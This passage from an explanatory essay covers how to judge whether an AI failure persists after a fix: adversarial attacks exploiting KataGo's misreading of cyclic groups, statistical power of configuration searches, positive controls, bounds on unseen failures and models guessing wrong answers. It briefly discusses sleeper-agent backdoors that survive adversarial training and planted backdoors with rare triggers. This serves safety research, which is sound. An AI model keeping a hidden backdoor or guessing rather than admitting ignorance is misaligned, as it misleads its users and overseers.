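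Several promising defences remain untested. The nine-round series ended because the researchers had used up their compute budget, and every attacker in it descended from the same cyclic attacker, so the training was less varied than one might expect from nine rounds. If finding attacks took less compute, a defender could train against many more kinds. A defender could also train a program against a population of opponents with different strategies, use methods that look for a strategy no opponent can exploit, or keep updating the program while attackers are learning to beat it.

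Tseng and colleagues think that training KataGo on a large enough collection of attacks might protect it fully, because it can learn to resist any fixed attack with little compute. However, they expect that a robust Go program will need significant design changes. In the terms used here, the weakness is persistent under these defences, but nobody has shown it to be intrinsic. Perfect play would in principle leave nothing to exploit, but it is not known whether a network of practical size can learn to play well enough on every kind of ring.

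### KataGo in 2026

Wu says in his interview with Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong, thanks to the added examples. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because a ring can be combined with many other complications, such as several groups racing to capture one another, and no training set can cover every combination. He expects the network to misjudge some large and unusual rings however many examples it is trained on.

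KataGo has changed a lot since the 2024 tests. According to its training site, it gained support for transformers in July 2026, and the main training run began switching to them on 25 August. The strongest network listed there is now a transformer trained on about 6.5 billion rows of data, roughly 50% more than the May 2024 version. In September, the developers noted that training problems were probably still limiting the transformers' performance.

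These networks may combine a transformer with training on cyclic positions, two defences that Tseng and colleagues tested only separately. The combination could work better than either alone, but the site's updates for 2025 and 2026 don't mention cyclic positions or report any tests with newly trained attackers. The earlier transformer's results are a reason not to assume that changing the architecture has fixed the weakness.

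Ke Jie, a Chinese professional who lost to the Go program AlphaGo in 2017, said in August 2026 that people can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be terrible players. According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he credited researchers who had used weak programs to beat strong ones, and said the trick can work even when the program starts with a nine-stone advantage. This suggests players still think the weakness is usable, but the report doesn't give the program's version or search settings, so we can't tell from it how vulnerable the newest KataGo is.

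In a more widely noticed defeat, KataGo lost two games to one in July 2026 to Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, who had a two-stone handicap in his favour. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) describes the deciding game as a calm contest over territory, in which Shin protected the lead that the handicap had given him. Shin won through ordinary strong play, so his victory is not evidence that the cyclic weakness remains.

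## How to measure the effort behind a failed fix

Tseng and colleagues reported the compute behind each Go defence, and for one defence they also reported the data mixtures and learning rates they had tried. Few reports of a failed fix give that much detail. But these figures describe effort, and a reader needs to know the attempt's power. Power is easiest to estimate from effort when the effort went into trying different settings.

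### Random tries and the chance of missing

A configuration is one complete choice of settings for a fix, such as its learning rate, batch size and number of training steps. A configuration "works" if it removes the failure at an acceptable capability cost. If a share s of all configurations would work and the fixer tries n of them at random, the chance that every one misses is

(1 − s)ⁿ

and the power is 1 minus that. If one configuration in ten would work, ten random tries all miss with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. A team that gives up after ten tries therefore had a power of only 0.65.

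| Share that would work | Chance that ten tries all miss | Tries needed to bring it below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.35 | 29 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.60 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.90 | 299 |

In practice nobody knows the share, and uncertainty about it lowers the power. Suppose every value from 0 to 0.2 is equally likely. The average is still 0.1, but the probability that 29 tries all miss rises from 0.05 to 0.17, because 29 tries are often too few when the true share is small.

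The calculation also assumes that the tries are independent and that the range searched contains something that works. Both assumptions fail if all the tries share the same weakness. Suppose there is a 40% chance that no configuration of the chosen method would work, although a different method would. In the other 60% of cases, one configuration in ten works. Then 29 tries have a power of 0.6 × 0.95, or 0.57. Another 29 tries of the same method would add less than 0.03, and no number of tries can raise the power above 0.6. Now suppose that in half of the cases where the first method can't work, one in ten configurations of a second method would. Then 29 tries of the second method would add at least 0.19.

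The multiplication attempts that added layers, data or training time to bare answers in the plain layout had this kind of blind spot.

### The expected best result

Many fixes reduce a failure without ending it, and reports usually give the best result without saying how many configurations the researchers tried. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) recommends reporting the expected best result after trying 1, 2, 3 or more random configurations. Researchers can calculate this from the scores of runs they have already done.

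Sort the B scores from lowest to highest, v₁ to v_B. If someone draws n scores at random, the chance that none is higher than vⱼ is (j/B)ⁿ. The expected best is therefore

sum over j of vⱼ × [(j/B)ⁿ − ((j − 1)/B)ⁿ]

For example, suppose five configurations of a fix lower a model's cheating rate by 0, 5, 10, 20 and 60 points. With n = 2, the weights are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, and the expected best reduction is 29.8 points.

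Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average. The formula allows the same run to be drawn twice, which wastes a try. They avoid this by averaging the best score over every set of n different runs, which gives vⱼ the weight C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(B, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. These are the results for the five configurations:

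| Configurations tried | Expected best, original formula | Expected best, corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 29.8 | 32.5 |
| 3 | 37.0 | 43.0 |
| 4 | 42.2 | 52.0 |
| 5 | 46.1 | 60.0 |

A team with time for one configuration would expect a 19-point reduction and might call the failure persistent, while a team that tried all five would report a 60-point reduction. The bias that Tang and colleagues found makes a fix look weaker than it is, which makes teams more likely to wrongly conclude that a failure is persistent.

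The results of real comparisons have also changed with the budget. Dodge and colleagues tested two kinds of model for judging the sentiment of sentences, a simple logistic regression classifier and a convolutional network, with 50 random configurations each. On average, logistic regression did better when fewer than ten configurations were tried, and the network did better with more. They also compared two ways of using ELMo, a pretrained language model. Freezing its weights worked better on a budget of six hours to a day, while fine-tuning them worked better with ten days. A team that stopped after a day could have reported, correctly for its budget, that fine-tuning didn't help.

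A flat curve doesn't mean that the search has found everything there is to find, because the original estimate levels off towards the best score in the record as n approaches B. Dodge and colleagues make no claim about what would happen beyond the number of runs done. If one configuration in ten works and a team has tried ten, there is a 35% chance that all ten failed. Both formulas would then give a curve that stays near zero.

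The bootstrap, a common way to calculate error bars, can be unreliable for this curve. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time by n = 20, even with 50 runs in each sample. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, developed confidence bands that keep their stated accuracy whatever the distribution of scores. For a failed fix, the upper edge of the band is useful because it shows the best result still consistent with the recorded runs.

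These methods all assume random search. When people tune by hand, each choice depends on earlier results, so the formulas no longer apply. The team can still publish a list of every configuration and its score.

### When more effort stops helping

An effort-response curve plots the failure rate against the effort put into the fix, measured in training examples, steps or compute. If the failure rate is still falling at the right-hand end, the attempt stopped too early to support a claim of persistence. Even a plateau can mislead, as it did with the multiplication network and with the Go attacker that improved suddenly after several hundred GPU-days.

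It is also hard to tell a plateau from a slow decline. Suppose that a model fails on 40% of test prompts after 100 training examples, 20% after 1,000 and 12% after 10,000. If each tenfold increase in examples removes the same fraction of whatever is removable, the rate is heading for a floor of

(r₁r₃ − r₂²) / (r₁ + r₃ − 2r₂)

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the three rates. Here that is (480 − 400) / (52 − 40), or 6.7%. But if the last rate were 10% instead of 12%, the floor would be zero. With 200 test prompts, a rate of 12% has a standard error of 2.3 points, so these measurements can't distinguish a failure that will level off at 6.7% from one that more training would eliminate. A fourth measurement at 100,000 examples would help more than any amount of curve fitting, since the two predictions there are 8.8% and 5%.

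How to interpret a plateau depends on whether the model has learned the training examples. In the multiplication case it had not, so the plateau reflected a problem with the training process. In Anthropic's adversarial training, the sleeper agents did learn to behave well on the training prompts, and only the backdoor remained. They had little left to learn from those prompts, so the plateau is good evidence that training on them doesn't remove the backdoor, but much weaker evidence about training on other prompts.

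A plateau can also come from using the same learning rate at every dataset size, since a rate that suits 1,000 examples may not suit 100,000. The fixer should retune it at several points along the curve and extend the curve well past the amount of effort that removes a similar failure.

### Positive controls

A positive control is a test on a case where the right result is already known. To check a fix, researchers can run it on a comparable failure that they know is removable, usually one they planted themselves. If the fix doesn't remove the planted failure either, the attempt provides little evidence that the original failure is persistent.

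Controls also allow a direct estimate of power. Suppose a fix removes all ten planted failures it is tried on. If its true power were 0.74, this would happen with probability 0.74¹⁰, or about 0.05, so at 95% confidence the power is at least 0.74. Showing that it is at least 0.95 at the same confidence would take 59 successes out of 59. The controls also have to differ substantially from each other, because ten copies of a single backdoor with different random seeds would mostly repeat the same measurement.

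The main difficulty is that a planted failure may be easier or harder to remove than a natural one. We might expect it to be easier because it is usually the last thing the model learned, it may come from a small adapter, and the training that planted it often included examples of the good behaviour. For instance, gradient difference seems to have had high power against the birthdays that Deeb and Roger planted, but low power against facts learned in pretraining.

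Planted failures can be unusually hard to fix because someone designed them to be, as with backdoors that have a rare trigger. A natural failure often appears on ordinary prompts, so developers can train against it directly.

Including some controls that are easier to remove than the target failure and some that are harder reduces this problem. If a fix removes controls that are probably harder than the target but leaves the target in place, that is strong evidence that the target is persistent. We learn little about the fix's strength against the target if it removes only the easy controls. Judging which controls are harder is uncertain, but trying a crude method such as pirate training on them first can help rank them.

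### Bounds on failures that nobody saw

The opposite problem arises when a fix seems to have worked and the tests find no failures at all. Zero failures in n independent tests doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing none is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n

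The usual test for emergent misalignment consists of eight questions, each asked 100 times. If none of the 800 answers is misaligned, the true rate could still be as high as 0.37%. At that rate, an agent carrying out 10,000 tasks a day would fail 37 times a day.

Even this bound is too optimistic, because 100 answers to the same question are not independent. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of answers by

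1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of answers per question and ρ measures how alike those answers are, from 0 to 1. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the 800 answers are worth about 73 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.37% to about 4%. If every answer to a question were the same, there would be only eight independent observations, and the exact bound would be 31%. Asking 800 different questions once each would be a much better use of the same number of answers. The bound also applies only to the kind of prompt tested.

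The formula also works for failed searches. If 29 random configurations have all failed, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of the configurations in that range would work, but 5% or 1% of them still might.

### Testing a claim of "no change"

Reports of failed fixes often cite a statistically nonsignificant difference as evidence that the fix had no effect, the same mistake as in the cancer-biology replications. Equivalence testing instead requires the researcher to show that any effect is too small to matter. The researcher chooses a margin in advance, the largest change that would be negligible, and then has to show that the true change lies within it. The standard method checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval falls inside the margin. This is equivalent to running two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a decrease larger than the margin and one to rule out an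 increase larger than the margin.

Suppose a model fails on 70% of prompts before a fix and 68% afterwards, with a margin of 5 points either way. The last two columns use different random prompts before and after the fix.

| Prompts in each test | 90% interval for the reduction | Evidence of "no change"? |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | −5.6 to 9.6 points | No |
| 2,000 | −0.4 to 4.4 points | Yes |
| 10,000 | 0.9 to 3.1 points | Yes |

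With 200 prompts, the fix might have reduced the failure rate by almost 10 points, so a claim of "no change" would be unjustified. With 10,000 prompts, the reduction is statistically significant but still too small to matter. The same test works for claims that a fix caused no loss of ability, because a small exam can easily miss a drop of several points.

The margin has to allow for normal variation between training runs, which Zhou's planned margin in the relearning experiment did not. Choosing the margin after seeing the results would be worse, since a wide enough margin makes any two models count as equivalent.

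### When the model itself is harder to fine-tune

A mitigation's power also depends on the model. The same recipe may work on one version and damage another, even if the two differ only in how long they were pretrained.

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. They chose the best learning rate for each version and averaged three runs. They found what they call catastrophic overtraining, where extra pretraining makes a model worse after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on ARC, a test of science questions, and performed only as well as a version with half as much pretraining.

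The saved versions came from one long run whose learning rate fell over time, so they differed in more than the amount of data. To avoid this, the researchers trained small models of 15 to 90 million weights from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, models with longer pretraining lost more of their ability to predict ordinary web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also damaged these models more. Choosing the best learning rate for the new task prevented the damage on some tasks but not others. After long enough pretraining, models fine-tuned on maths or code got worse at ordinary text, and models fine-tuned on two classification tasks got worse at those tasks.

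A simplified mathematical model suggests why. A small linear network learns the features of its pretraining data one at a time, and fine-tuning can change only the features it has already learned. Let σ be a feature's strength in the pretraining data and τ its strength in the fine-tuning data. If the network never learned the feature, its error on the pretraining data includes σ². If it learned the feature and fine-tuning then moved it to τ, the error includes (τ − σ)². With σ = 1 and τ = 3, the feature adds 4 to the error if it was learned and then fine-tuned, but only 1 if it was never learned. Longer pretraining therefore gives fine-tuning more learned features to disturb. Penalising large changes during fine-tuning limits the damage, but also limits how well the network learns the new task.

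Later work suggests that the effect is partly avoidable. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compared switching abruptly to the fine-tuning data with switching gradually and with mixing in some pretraining text throughout. Both alternatives kept strong performance on the new task and reduced the damage from overtraining. Pretraining choices also matter. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) trained nine versions of a model with about a billion weights and fine-tuned each on six reasoning datasets. Stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small during pretraining, led to better results after fine-tuning, and the best model before fine-tuning was not always the best afterwards.

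None of these experiments tried to fix a failure, but they affect how to measure a fix's strength. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) describes overtrained models as more prone to learn new features and to forget old ones. A fix might therefore remove the failure easily and still count as unsuccessful because it damages other capabilities. The failure could then look intrinsic when the real cause is fragile weights. Trying the same fix on an earlier checkpoint, or with some pretraining text mixed in, would help to tell the two apart. Positive controls should also use the same checkpoint as the real target.

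Springer and colleagues did not find catastrophic overtraining in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens, and their experiments did not include RL. How much catastrophic overtraining affects today's largest models is unknown.

### What differences between models can show

When one model has a failure and another doesn't, the difference may not prove that the failure can be fixed. Guessing is a good test of this inference, because leading models differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer when they could have admitted that they didn't know.

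Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from a company that evaluates AI models, calls the measure a hallucination rate:

rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + unanswered questions)

In autumn 2026, the rates among leading models ranged from 4% to 59%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The Google models ran at high reasoning effort and the others at maximum.

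A low rate is easy to achieve at the expense of usefulness, since a model that refused every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, scores 8%. The rate therefore has to be read alongside accuracy. The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the published figures are enough to work out roughly what three of the models do with 100 questions:

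| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |

Gemini 4 Carbon is good evidence that a leading model doesn't have to guess half the time. It scored 60 on the company's overall index of ability in November, one point above Claude Opus 5.5, but avoiding wrong guesses counts for 5% of that index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If that part of the score is 100 minus the guessing rate, Carbon's advantage there is worth about two points, and without it Carbon would be slightly behind. It also got about seven fewer questions in 100 right. Someone who can accept that loss has good reason to think that leading models don't have to guess often, but others could still argue that the most accurate models do.

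A comparison between two OpenAI models counts against that argument. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. So less guessing doesn't always come with lower accuracy. But GPT-6 Astra was a new and more capable model, so its greater knowledge could have offset some accuracy lost by declining to guess.

Small changes in the test can also affect the rate a lot. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 15% in September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and 4% in October, after Artificial Analysis removed easy and public questions, added new ones and corrected others. GPT-6 Astra's rate barely moved, from 51% to 50%. The rate can also depend on reasoning effort, which users control. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 11% at high effort and 4% at medium. Each model's rate covers only the questions it didn't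 get right, so models are measured on different questions, and a more accurate model's are probably harder.

The largest gap in this evidence is that the rates come from finished models and don't show whether anyone tried to reduce the guessing, or how hard they tried. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out that ordinary exams don't penalize wrong answers, which rewards developers for training models to attempt everything. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% could mean that the failure is hard to fix, or that the developer had other priorities. To find out, someone would have to train that model to decline questions it can't answer, try enough configurations to have a reasonable chance of finding a fix if one exists, and record how many right answers the model lost for each wrong one it avoided.
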